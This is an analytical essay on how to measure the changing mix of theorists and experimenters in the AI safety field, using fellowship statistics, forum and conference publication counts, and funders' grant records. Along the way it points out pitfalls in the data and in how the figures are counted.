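Many tables of fellows' backgrounds give the level of their degrees. These figures depend on whether people still studying for a degree are counted as having it. Rocket and colleagues report that 10% of the winter 2023–24 fellows had a PhD, and that 28% had one or were studying for one.

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for another 40% and a PhD for 20%. The share of PhDs in the next cohort was half that if only completed PhDs count, but considerably higher than 20% if PhD students are included. The alumni had also had up to two years since taking part to finish their degrees.

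A more serious problem appears in the MATS analysis *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, which covers all applicants, accepted or not. The totals column below is not in the original.

| Applicants for | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | 98% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | 98% |
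| Summer 2025 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | 98% |
| Winter 2026 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | 101% |
| Summer 2026 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | 75% |

The share of applicants with doctorates appears to fall from 28% to 8% within a few months, but the table leaves out people with no recorded education level. The shares for summer 2026 add up to only 75%, so a quarter of the applicants are missing and the true doctoral share could be anything from 8% to 33%. The apparent fall is therefore weak evidence that engineers are replacing academics.

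Most of the missing people appear to be doctoral applicants. The doctoral share dropped by 20 points as 25 points went missing, while the shares for bachelor's and master's degrees hardly changed. If doctoral applicants account for 20 of the 25 missing points, their actual share did not change. The most likely explanation is that the 2026 form worded the doctoral answers differently and the software failed to recognise them, though only the original answers could confirm this.

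The written summary describes a growing share of applicants with bachelor's degrees and a modest fall in doctorates, but in the table the bachelor's share fell from 44% to 35%, and the doctoral share rose in every cohort until the faulty figures for summer 2026. Adding up the shares for each cohort takes a minute and would have caught the faulty figures. It is worth doing for every table of this kind before interpreting it.

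Even perfect data on degree levels would not test the claim about mathematicians and engineers. If a programme replaced ten people who had doctorates in mathematics with ten who had doctorates in machine learning, its education table would not change. A fall in doctorates might only mean that the programme had started to admit younger mathematicians.

A fellow's degree subject does not show what work they do. MATS tells prospective applicants that many successful fellows come from mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies, and that previous machine learning experience helps but is not required. Researchers would therefore need to record each fellow's field of study, the skills used in their project and the job that followed in separate columns.

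### Who finds work

Admission shows what selectors want, but not whether an employer will later pay for it. In the 2024 survey, 49% of alumni were working or interning on AI alignment or control. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and may have been living on grants or savings. MATS now reports on its admissions page that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but it doesn't separate employees from independent researchers.

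Neither figure distinguishes theorists from experimenters. If 80% of Empirical fellows found jobs and 40% of Theory fellows did, that would be strong evidence that employers prefer engineers, and much harder to explain away than admissions numbers. MATS knows which streams its fellows joined and could publish the comparison, which would have to account for Theory fellows who choose to return to university.

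The unsigned analysis includes a later survey, from 2025, with 123 replies. The survey does not help much because alumni chose whether to respond, and those who were successful and engaged were more likely to do so. The MATS analysis also lists all 18 respondents from one group as working at leading AI companies and 94% of them as working at AI safety organisations, so the categories must overlap or contain mistakes.

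Alumni can also create demand for staff by founding organisations. Respondents to the 2024 survey credited MATS with helping them to found several, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory. New organisations hire people suited to their founders' agendas. A programme's choice of mentors in one year can therefore affect what employers look for a few years later, which partly explains why admissions and job advertisements agree.

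### Other programmes, past and present

MATS is only one route into the field. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants in nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. Another 118 came from GovAI, which trains people in AI governance, and a combined 95 came from two other policy programmes and one for journalists. Roughly a third of the participants therefore came through programmes that do not train engineers, so the MATS figures cannot represent newcomers to AI safety in general.

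Clay's data also show that adding up intakes can count people more than once. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. The numbers for the nine programmes add up to 665, 18 more than the total, presumably because some people attended two of them. A researcher combining admissions lists should match names first and count each person once, or the people who take longest to find a job will be counted most often.

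By Clay's quick estimate, about 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety. He had no formal definition of such work and relied on AI tools and his own judgement, and he asks readers to treat the number as a rough indication. It may also be too high, because he could find only people who mention a fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field have less reason to mention it. This bias affects every study of this type.

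That bias could also distort the record of how skills have changed. If mathematicians left AI safety more often than engineers because there were fewer jobs for them, profiles collected today would undercount mathematicians in early cohorts and make the shift towards engineering look smaller than it was.

Clay does not tabulate what the fellows studied, but he lists academic background and the preferences of different fellowships among the questions his dataset could answer. LinkedIn profiles usually list degree subjects, and he offers access to the dataset on request. Coding the subjects for 647 people would take a few days and give the field a table of what its trainees studied rather than how long they spent at university.

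The same approach could cover earlier years. MIRI began running summer fellowships in 2015, and AI Safety Camp, where participants form teams to work on research projects, started in 2018. Matching old participant lists with CVs from the time would capture people who later left the field and removed the programme from their profiles. The dataset would also need a column for programme purpose. PIBBSS, for instance, set out to bring researchers who study intelligence in biological and social systems into AI safety, and Clay notes that it aims at people with PhDs. An increase in biologists there would be evidence that its recruitment worked, but very little evidence that employers wanted biologists.

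## Counting forum posts and papers by topic

Researchers' posts and papers are public, easy to count and dated, so they can cover years before the job-board data or MATS's admissions begin. But a topic's share of them can change without anyone changing jobs, if its authors write more, publish somewhere else or become easier to find.

### From dated posts to a trend

Around 2018, the team behind LessWrong created the Alignment Forum, a curated site for technical research. Every post on it also appears on LessWrong, where most of the discussion happens. About half of the people Thibodeau and colleagues surveyed in 2022 called the Forum their main platform for sharing research. Any posts on it from 2014 must have first appeared elsewhere, so its early record depends on which posts someone chose to import.

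To compute a trend, a researcher collects the posts with their dates, assigns each one a topic, and divides the number of posts on each topic in a period by the total for that period. Counting a post on two topics as half a post for each makes the shares add up to 100%.

The simplest way to assign topics is to use the tags that readers add to posts. But readers may add a tag years after a post appeared, and they are more likely to do so for posts that people still read. Suppose a forum has 100 theory posts from 2016 and 100 from 2024, and readers have tagged 40 of the old ones and 90 of the new ones. A chart of the tag would show theory more than doubling, even though the number of theory posts had not changed. Grouping posts by their wording treats old and new ones alike, but someone still has to decide what each group is about.

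### The 2022 clustering study

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) took the second approach in *Researching Alignment Research*, which they also cite as *Understanding AI Alignment Research*. They analysed articles from the Alignment Forum and arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference accepts them.

The language model SPECTER turned each article's title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorted the articles into groups. It starts with a set number of centre points, assigns each article to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers chose five groups because adding more improved the fit only slightly. To name the groups, they skimmed the articles and looked at who had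 written the most in each.

- Agent alignment concerns systems that take actions, usually trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).
- Alignment foundations is formal and conceptual work, and is the closest to agent foundations.
- Tool alignment concerns systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models.
- AI governance covers politics, economics, military questions and ethics.
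- Value alignment is about working out what people want and keeping AI from acting against it.

Most of the field's seminal work was in alignment foundations, which fits the idea that theory came first. Most research on this topic was on the Forum, and it had little connection to the more applied research on agents and tools.

The arXiv data also showed a false decline in publications in the most recent years, which surprised Kirchner and colleagues. They had started from a bibliography compiled in early 2020 and added later papers very cautiously. To find what they had missed, they trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the papers they cite, ran it on arXiv's AI category, and kept every paper that scored above 75%. With these papers included, publications rose rapidly instead of falling.

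This matters for the claim about theorists because the missing papers were on arXiv, while most of the theory was on the Forum. In the first version of the data, theory's share would probably have appeared to grow, or at least to shrink more slowly than it really did. Even the corrected data end in 2022, before ChatGPT, so the study is now useful mainly as history.

### Posts, authors and votes

Kirchner and colleagues also found that a few people wrote a large part of the literature. Six researchers had more than 60 articles each, and output was most unequal in alignment foundations. A count of posts therefore gives a lot of weight to a few prolific theorists. The invented figures below show how much the choice of unit can matter.

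| | Theory | Experiments | Theory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Different authors | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| Total votes | 1,800 | 2,200 | 45% |

Counting authors comes closest of the three measures to a headcount, although it gives someone who posts once the same weight as a full-time researcher. Votes measure what readers like, and they accumulate faster as a site gains readers, so it is safer to compare votes only among posts from the same year.

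The mix of topics on a forum can change quickly, as it did on LessWrong. The site has six core tags for broad subjects, including AI, rationality and community, and in 2021 none of them covered more than 30% of posts. From April 2022 the number of AI posts rose sharply while the number under most other core tags stayed about level, and by late that year the front page was often almost entirely about AI. AI's share was even higher among posts with more votes.

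The LessWrong team suggested several causes: two alarming posts by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, the release of the AI models PaLM and DALL-E 2, and the arrival of new full-time researchers through programmes such as MATS. Only the last is a change in the workforce, and the tags changed faster than any workforce could have. The team also began to promote posts on rationality and planned to change the site's default filters, so tag counts and votes after 2022 may partly reflect what the team chose to show people.

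### Conference papers from 2020 to 2025

The best recent evidence on topics comes from *Whose Safety?*, a paper mainly about how AI research treats harm to Black people. It used language models to read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and identified 2,182 as safety research. The topic counts below are calculated from its percentages.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
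| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Agent foundations | 6 (17.6%) | 8 (0.6%) |
| Interpretability and monitoring | 19 (55.9%) | 417 (32.5%) |
| Attacking, testing and constraining models | 6 (18%) | about 770 (60%) |

Agent foundations' share of safety papers fell from more than a sixth to almost zero, even though the number of agent foundations papers rose from 6 to 8. This is the clearest case in any of the sources of a topic's share collapsing without a drop in the amount of work. One paper more or less in 2020 would have changed the starting share by about 3 percentage points.

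The definition of safety affects these figures more than the accuracy of the language models does. *Whose Safety?* used a narrow definition, centred on highly capable systems and catastrophic risk, and put the reliability of ordinary models in a separate class. Roytburg and Miller had used a broader definition for many of the same papers. Only 27% of the 1,882 papers they had classed as safety also counted as safety under the narrower definition.

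The definition can even change which topic is largest. A BlueDot-funded project sorted every paper accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the same ten conferences. Its largest topic in 2020–2022 was adversarial robustness, or making models resist inputs designed to fool them. In *Whose Safety?*, interpretability already made up over half of safety papers in 2020. The most likely reason for the difference is that *Whose Safety?* counts robustness as safety only for language models and agents, which excludes most of the older work on image classifiers. The two agree on agent foundations, which accounted for 27 of 2,328 papers, or about 1%, in the BlueDot-funded project.

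*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the academic literature, covers a third selection of papers, with a different mix of topics. Much of the research is about safe reinforcement learning, and the distinctive words include "robust", "control" and "agent". Counting these keywords can be misleading. An "agent" in reinforcement learning is usually just the program being trained, so the word is not evidence that a paper belongs to agent foundations. "Alignment" is even more misleading, because it can also mean lining up images or genetic sequences.

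Most people who wrote these papers may not belong to the AI safety workforce. The BlueDot-funded project searched the full texts for known safety organisations and funders, and found a verified connection in about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers. For 2026 it found one in 150 of 954 papers, or 16%. That share is a minimum, since the search used a fixed list of organisations and could miss some acknowledgements. Even so, most of the growth in safety papers seems to come from researchers outside the employers in McAleese's table. Topic trends in conference papers mainly reflect what interests machine-learning academics, and only secondarily whom safety organisations employ.

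### The Shallow Review's lists of outputs

Arb Research's annual review, which also gives the headcount estimates by agenda, includes posts and preprints that never reach a conference. The 2025 edition lists 10 outputs for agent foundations, 34 for capability evaluations and 44 for sparse coding, a method of breaking a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. All the entries it groups under theory add up to 65 outputs, about 8% of the roughly 830 in the whole list. (A few outputs may appear more than once.)

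For some topics, the review and the conferences give opposite impressions.

| Topic | Arb Research, one year | Ten conferences, six years |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 | 37 |
| Control | 22 | 2 |
| Scheming and deception | 20 | 14 |
| Capability evaluations | 34 | 11 (dangerous capabilities only) |

In the review, control has more than twice as many outputs as agent foundations, but among conference papers, agent foundations has 18 times as many as control. Control is a newer subject, and its researchers often publish online without going through a conference. A count of only conference papers would therefore miss most of the work on control, which employs many experimenters.

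The review would also be a poor source for a trend, because its number of links depends partly on how hard the reviewers searched. It has appeared every year since 2023, with about 200 links that year, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Its *Methodology* page explains the increase by saying "We looked harder and the field has grown." The same page puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, which would have raised the count from 300 to only 360. If outputs instead grew as fast as safety papers at the ten conferences, which rose from 580 to 1,282, there would have been about 660 links. On these two estimates, the harder search would account for between 140 and 440 of the 800 links.

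A more thorough search can change the mix of topics as well as the total. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the reviewers made an effort to find work that did not appear on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. In 2025 they added a systematic search of arXiv for phrases such as "AI safety", and collected all the papers of about 120 researchers. Kirchner and colleagues had found that theory was concentrated on the Alignment Forum, so searching elsewhere probably adds mostly experiments. Theory's share of the list could fall simply because the reviewers found more of other kinds of work.

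The categories changed too. In 2024 the top-level headings included "Understand existing models" and "Control the thing". In 2025 the main division was between black-box methods, which study a model from the outside, and white-box methods, which look inside it. Evaluations moved out of the section on understanding models and into their own. The reviewers also based fewer entries on particular people or groups. Simplex, for example, had its own entry in 2024 with two outputs. The nearest entry in 2025 covers the geometry of models' representations in general and has 13 outputs. Treating the two as one topic would show a sixfold rise, largely because the 2025 entry is broader. To compare the years properly, someone would have to sort all three years' links again under one set of categories.

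Automated collection adds a different kind of error. The reviewers used language models to filter links and extract details, and went through the filtered links by hand because the software had missed things. But a commenter from AE Studio reported that the entry on its work listed three outputs with correct links but invented titles. The entry also cited a critique that did not seem to exist, with a link that was clearly a placeholder.

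The number of outputs in that entry was still correct, so the error would not have affected a simple count. But a method that sorts papers by title would have used text that no researcher wrote. Opening a random sample of links is a quick way to check for such errors. If 50 sampled links all match their titles, the error rate in the full list is probably below 6%.

### How equal groups produce unequal counts

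Theorists and experimenters publish at different rates and in different places, and no amount of careful sorting removes this problem. Contaldi (2026) uses an identity that makes it easy to see:

papers = authors × papers per author ÷ authors per paper

The identity also holds for a whole workforce if the average includes people who publish nothing. Suppose a field employs 50 theorists and 50 experimenters. Each theorist writes alone and finishes a paper every two years. Experimenters work in teams of four, and each contributes to six papers a year. Theorists also post their ideas on a forum much more often than experimenters do.

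| In one year | Theorists | Experimenters | Theory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Papers | 50 × 0.5 ÷ 1 = 25 | 50 × 6 ÷ 4 = 75 | 25% |
| Forum posts, one author each | 50 × 6 = 300 | 50 × 1 = 50 | 86% |

Theorists make up half of the staff but write 25% of the papers and 86% of the forum posts. The worst mistake would be to use forum posts for the early years, when there were few papers, and conference papers for the recent ones. Theory's share would then seem to fall from 86% to 25% even if nobody had been hired or dismissed. People in AI safety make a similar comparison when they contrast the old Forum with today's conferences, so some of the shift they remember could be a change in where they look.

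Constant publication rates would distort the level of each share much more than its trend, but the rates are now changing fast. Contaldi studied monthly submissions to arXiv and found a break in their growth between December 2025 and February 2026, just after companies released AI agents that can work alone for extended periods. Mathematics papers with no computer-science listing rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. In theoretical particle physics, growth over the first nine months of the year rose from 4% in 2025 to 22% in 2026, while in experimental particle physics it fell from 14% to 11%. The main AI category showed no break.

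The timing does not prove that AI agents were the cause. Nobody has tested whether papers on agent foundations follow the same pattern as mathematics. If they do, theory's share of safety papers could recover in 2026 without any new theorists. In the example above, tripling the theorists' output would raise their papers from 25 to 75 and their share from 25% to 50%.

Counting authors would only partly solve this, because about two-thirds of the increase in mathematics came from more authors rather than the same people writing more. Since October 2026, arXiv has also limited each person to two new submissions a month, so later counts are not comparable with earlier ones.

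Some work never becomes public. Arb Research mostly leaves out privately shared documents, and Kirchner and colleagues noted that researchers may not publish on some important topics because doing so could be dangerous. AI companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. If most of their unpublished safety work involves training and testing models, as their job advertisements suggest, counts of public writing understate the share of the workforce doing experimental work. Theorists who keep their results private would have the opposite effect, but there are far fewer of them.

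### From topic to skill

A topic shows which problem an author worked on but only hints at the method they used. In the 2022 study, the most prolific authors differed sharply between groups, which suggests that most people specialise. But Stuart Armstrong, a theorist who mentored for MATS's first open programme, published heavily in all five groups.

Recording papers' methods separately from their topics gives a better indication of researchers' skills. *Whose Safety?* does this and reports that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics (scores calculated by a computer). Papers containing only proofs or philosophical argument would not need such metrics, so they can make up at most about 6% of the total. This limit is better evidence that published safety research is now experimental than the small share of papers on agent foundations, because it covers theoretical work on every topic.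 The data cannot show how many mathematicians are involved, because a paper with a theorem and a small experiment is counted in the 94%.

Papers with several authors often don't show who did what. One person may have proved the theorem while four others trained the models, but all five get the same topic. AI agents now make even a solo paper an unreliable record of its author's skills. The physicist Contaldi, for example, directed an AI model that collected his data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft. Someone classifying that paper by its methods would credit him with programming and statistics that the model supplied. Contribution statements, where papers include them, would be a better source, provided that they also list the work done by AI.

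## Sorting grants by what they pay for

Funders publish the dates and amounts of many of their grants, so an analyst could use them to track which kinds of safety work funders have paid for since 2014. But most grants support a project or an organisation without specifying a skill, so the analyst has to infer it from a short description.

Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* is a typical grant record. It lists a recipient (MIRI), an award date (August 2016), an amount ($500,000) and a purpose ("general support"). Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donors behind Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy filed the grant under risks from advanced AI, a category that ranges from mathematics to lobbying. MIRI (2016) announced that the money would support both its agent foundations and its machine-learning agendas,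 but did not say how much would go to each. An analyst who relied on MIRI's reputation to choose a narrower category would probably choose theory, which would leave out the machine-learning work.

Open Philanthropy made the grant despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research, after reviewing five of the institute's best results, so the grant doesn't show that the funder wanted more agent foundations research. It later gave MIRI much more, with $3.75 million over three years in October 2017 (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*) and $2.65 million over two years in February 2019 (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). Although MIRI is the best-known theory institute, it expected to spend most of the 2017 grant on salaries for research engineers and support staff as well as researchers, as Good Ventures noted.

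Sorting by recipient can go wrong in other ways. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 to help programmers and other technical people move into AI safety, and paid $100,000 through MIRI to AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop. Neither grant paid for MIRI's mathematical research. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support* reproduces a record of three grants to three organisations, all for one project led by Owain Evans on situational awareness in AI models, so a count of recipients would record one research team as three.

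### Spending from 2014 to 2017

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that organisations working explicitly on existential risk from superintelligent AI spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. Nearly all the 2014 money went to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and MIRI, in roughly equal shares. FHI spent its share on macrostrategy, the study of how humanity's long-term future might go, and MIRI spent its share on a technical agenda that put little emphasis on deep learning.

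This is better evidence for the mathematical half of the 2014 claim than the headcounts are. It also somewhat supports the philosophical half, although macrostrategy is not the same as philosophy and FHI recruited from several disciplines. The analysis put Google DeepMind's safety group at 3 to 4 FTEs at the end of 2016, most of whom had just joined, while McAleese's table has 30 for that year. The lower figure is based on anecdotes about hiring, but it was written at the time, and it suggests that the versions of McAleese's 2014 count without DeepMind are more accurate.

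The next big change came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, which ran a grants programme funded mostly by Elon Musk. *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced that FLI had chosen 37 teams from almost 300 proposals and planned to give them about $7 million. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives the total as $6.5 million.

The first eleven projects described on FLI's page can be sorted as follows.

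- Five concern strategy, policy or ethics: AI Impacts' forecasting, a summit on AI and jobs, a series of workshops on machine ethics, a model for deciding which safety projects to fund, and a risk analysis of superintelligence.
- Three involve building or testing systems: planning software with ethical limits, software that infers what program a user wants, and a method for guiding self-improving machines through experience.
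- Two are theoretical. One seeks formal foundations for well-behaved agents, and the other programs existing proofs about self-reference into software.
- One, about systems that predict what a human operator would have done, could be theoretical or empirical.

These 11 may not resemble the other 26. Still, none of the descriptions mentions neural networks or deep learning. The empirical projects needed programmers, but it isn't clear that they needed the machine-learning engineers that safety employers recruit today.

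The size of each grant matters too. FLI set aside $1.5 million for a research centre on AI strategy and policy (Oxford Martin School, *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*) and gave AI Impacts $49,310 (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). Counting each as one governance grant ignores a roughly thirtyfold difference in funding.

### When the money arrives and who passes it on

FLI awarded its grants in 2015, but the teams spent the money over several years. *Changes in funding* assumes that they spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. If it had instead counted the full $6.5 million in 2015, the field's spending would have seemed to fall from about $9.8 million in 2015 to about $4.2 million in 2016, when it had in fact doubled.

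Open Philanthropy's three-year grant to MIRI creates the same problem. A chart by award date shows $3.75 million in 2017 and nothing from that grant in 2018 or 2019, though MIRI had about $1.25 million a year to spend from it. To compare money with headcounts, a researcher should divide each grant over its term. Some funders also deliberately pay in arrears. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says the institute normally does so monthly.

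When one funder gives money to another to distribute (regranting), adding up both funders' grants can count the same money twice. Open Philanthropy contributed $1.186 million to FLI's 2015 programme. Adding that to FLI's $6.5 million would overstate what the researchers received by 18%. Projects can also be counted twice. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four Canadian projects belong to both the UK's Alignment Project and a 16-project Canadian programme, so adding the two programmes' totals would include those four in both.

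### What Open Philanthropy invited and what it funded

A call for proposals shows what work a funder wants to support. In its 2021 call, Open Philanthropy accepted only projects working with deep-learning systems, so a mathematician whose work did not involve such systems was not eligible. It offered each project up to $1 million over two years and named four directions: measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making models truthful and honest.

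The awards came in April 2022, and Open Philanthropy put them all into one database record. The record has changed at least twice since then.

| Version of the record | Total | Named recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $14,459,002 | 24 |
| March 2024 | $15,700,072 | 23 |
| May 2025 | $16,604,737 | 24 |

The total grew by 15%, although the award date stayed the same. The names changed more than the count suggests. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* listed four people without an institution in 2022, and all four are missing from the version updated in March 2024. The funder may have moved their grants to separate records, but someone using only the latest version would conclude that every recipient worked at a university or research institute. Anyone building a time series should save a dated copy of the database.

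Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* has the latest list of recipients, with eight under truthful and honest AI, seven under human feedback, six under interpretability, two under measuring risks, which the call had listed first, and one under "other". The call was therefore a good guide to the general kind of work Open Philanthropy would fund, but not to how much of each kind. All 24 count as empirical under the terms of the call, though we can't tell from a list of names how much theory each project involved.

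Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) was larger, with about $40 million planned over five months and 21 research areas. Most of the areas involve experiments on language models, such as finding inputs that make them misbehave or testing whether they fake good behaviour during training. Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favourites and set a high bar for three: conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI, entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and new model designs that are easier to understand.

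Theoretical work was still eligible, including the study of why models generalise well or badly. One of Open Philanthropy's favourite areas, estimating the probability of misbehaviour too rare to find by testing, could suit a mathematician. It also admitted that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew. Open Philanthropy had a separate call for AI governance, so the lack of governance topics here isn't evidence that it was uninterested in them.

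Open Philanthropy already doubted agent foundations in 2016, when its first grant to MIRI was small, so the two calls may not show it abandoning theory. Although it increased its support in 2017, its later preference for experiments looks more like an old view backed by a much larger budget than a change of mind. If so, part of the shift in the field's funding is a composition effect, in which a funder long sceptical of this kind of theory came to provide more of the money.

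### A fund that went looking for theorists

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recruits engineers for its own teams, but its grants programme has different priorities. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute wrote that it deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". It organised its questions by academic discipline, roughly from most theoretical to most empirical.

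The programme received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the funded projects cover fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Public announcements describe nine of the 60 projects in enough detail to try to classify them.

| Project | Classification |
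|---|---|
| Economic theory of incentives and information for controlling AI | Theoretical |
| Game-theoretic safety guarantees | Theoretical |
| A mathematical model of misalignment | Theoretical |
| LawZero's "Scientist AI", a system designed to be safe | Empirical |
| Simulated physics data for testing how models learn | Empirical |
| A training method whose results are easier to predict | Mixed |
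| Statistics of corrective training | Mixed |
| Statistics of very rare failures | Mixed |
| What data an AI needs to reflect people's honest preferences | Unclear |

Three of the nine projects are clearly theoretical, and the number could be as high as seven. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes the mathematical model and the preferences project. Press offices chose which projects to describe, so the sample isn't random. Labels can also change with the context. Surya Ganguli of Stanford is one of the researchers on the training method, which draws on theory but includes large-scale tests. Open Philanthropy's deep-learning record also lists him under interpretability, where his grant counts as empirical.

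UK AISI's choices show that at least one major funder thought theory was undersupplied, but not that safety employers were looking for theorists, since the institute set out to correct the field's priorities rather than follow them. If a third of the programme's £27 million paid for theory, that would be £9 million, several times what the whole field spent in 2014, though theory could still be a small share of the field's spending today.

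Two sources describe the £27 million differently. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* described it as money that would be made available, with a second round to come. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later described more than £27 million as already awarded in the first round, and said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. Dividing £27 million by 60 gives an average grant of £450,000 only if the later description is right.

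### Breakdowns by research area

McAleese, who made the headcounts by organisation, also wrote *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, last updated in January 2025. He estimates that funders gave $111.2 million to AI safety in 2024, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy. But he divides the money by funder, not research area, so his figures don't show whether theory gained or lost funding.

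*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorts the grants in Open Philanthropy's database by research area. It excludes policy grants and groups the rest into empirical, theory, forecasting and evaluating, fieldbuilding, and other. Most of the labels are based only on the grants' names. Of $28 million in technical grants made in 2024, 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, mostly because of a single call for tests of language models. The rest of Open Philanthropy's technical funding fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to a projected $10.8 million in 2024.

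Those categories obscure the change in skills. Testing a language model is an experiment on a trained model, but this scheme puts it in a different cluster from "empirical" work. The empirical cluster could therefore shrink in a year when most of the money paid for experiments.

The fall in other technical grants doesn't necessarily mean Open Philanthropy wanted less of that work. Favaloro, who made technical grants there, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited these grants. He added that his team had looked for opportunities it had missed and found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

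Estimates for the same funder in the same year also differ by a factor of five, because they count different things. The last column shows what share of each estimate a hypothetical $3 million theory grant would make up.

| Source | Open Philanthropy grants counted | Total for 2024 | Share of a $3 million grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* | Technical alignment and oversight | About $12 million | 25% |
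| *Brief analysis* | All technical safety, for part of the year | $28 million | 11% |
| McAleese | AI safety as a whole | $63.6 million | 5% |

More recent totals use even broader definitions. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from 2026, puts Coefficient Giving's public grants in 2025 at $400 million, across 226 awards from two of its funds. That is about six times McAleese's $63.6 million for the year before, but an unknown part of the increase comes from the broader definition. Even within one database, sorting by the funder's labels can miss relevant spending. According to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, Open Philanthropy used the label "capacity building" for a grant of about $1 million for ARENA, which trains machine-learning engineers for alignment work.

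The Long-Term Future Fund is a smaller funder that supports individuals, independent researchers and people changing careers. McAleese estimates that it gave $4 million to AI safety in 2024, out of $5.4 million in total. Its median AI safety grant was $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. Despite its small budget, the fund is important for counting people, because headcounts by organisation miss many independent researchers. But its public record is least useful for recent years because, according to the bulletin, it has not posted a payout report for a long time. The fund also regrants money from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $3.1 million in 2023.

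### Why dollars and people diverge

Suppose a funder spends $1 million a year on salaries and overheads for five theorists, and the same for five experimenters, plus $1 million on computing for the experiments. Experiments then receive $2 million of the $3 million, or 67% of the money, but employ only half of the people. If the computing bill doubles the next year, the experiments' share of the money rises to 75% with no new hires.

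To turn money into people, an analyst has to divide the amount spent on each type of work, *M*, by its cost per person, *c*. With two types, the experimenters' share of the workforce is

(M_exp / c_exp) ÷ (M_exp / c_exp + M_theory / c_theory)

In the example, an experimenter costs $400,000 and a theorist $200,000, so $2 million and $1 million each pay for five people.

The difference in costs is realistic. McAleese calculated from tax returns that total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs experiments on AI models. If both had the same wage bill, Redwood would account for 67% of their combined spending. Two organisations are too few to establish a general rule, and the ratios reflect spending on office space and events as well as computing. But a researcher who treats funding shares as headcount shares will probably overstate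 the number of experimenters.

UK AISI offers cloud computing and credits for using AI models alongside its grants, so an analyst who counts only cash would miss part of the cost of experiments. By contrast, Grace's FLI grant and a small FHI grant together paid for one part-time researcher for a little over a year. FLI's funding for a summit on AI and jobs paid mainly for the event. Grants would be much easier to convert into headcounts if funders published the number of FTEs that each one supports.

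### Safety staff whom no grant pays for

AI companies pay their safety researchers from revenue and investment, so those researchers don't appear in grant databases. The databases do include money that companies give to outsiders, such as OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project. An analyst could see a company's name in the data and wrongly assume that the data also cover its safety team.

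McAleese estimated the missing amount for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Conjecture by multiplying the size of each safety team by the average salary there, then doubling the result to cover other costs. The total was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He thought this was probably too low because companies spend much more on computing than nonprofits do.

Leaving out the companies makes the field look more theoretical than it is. Suppose half of the $111.2 million in 2024 grants and all $32 million of company spending paid for experiments. Including the companies would raise the experimental share from 50% to 61%, or to 66% at the top of McAleese's range.

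Company pay distorts trends in the other direction. *Changes in funding* assumes that each company safety researcher costs $300,000 a year, and notes that its estimate of a researcher's cost could rise about tenfold if they moved from a lightly funded nonprofit to OpenAI. By early 2017, several leading researchers had moved from MIRI, FHI and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI. In a funding chart, each move looks like rapid growth in company research, even though the same person is doing the work and may be using the same mathematical training.

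## Combining the sources into one estimate

Averaging the published percentages would not give a meaningful figure, because they are shares of different things: staff, vacancies, fellows, papers and dollars. A small team could produce a better estimate by classifying all the original records under one set of rules.

### Whom to count, and when

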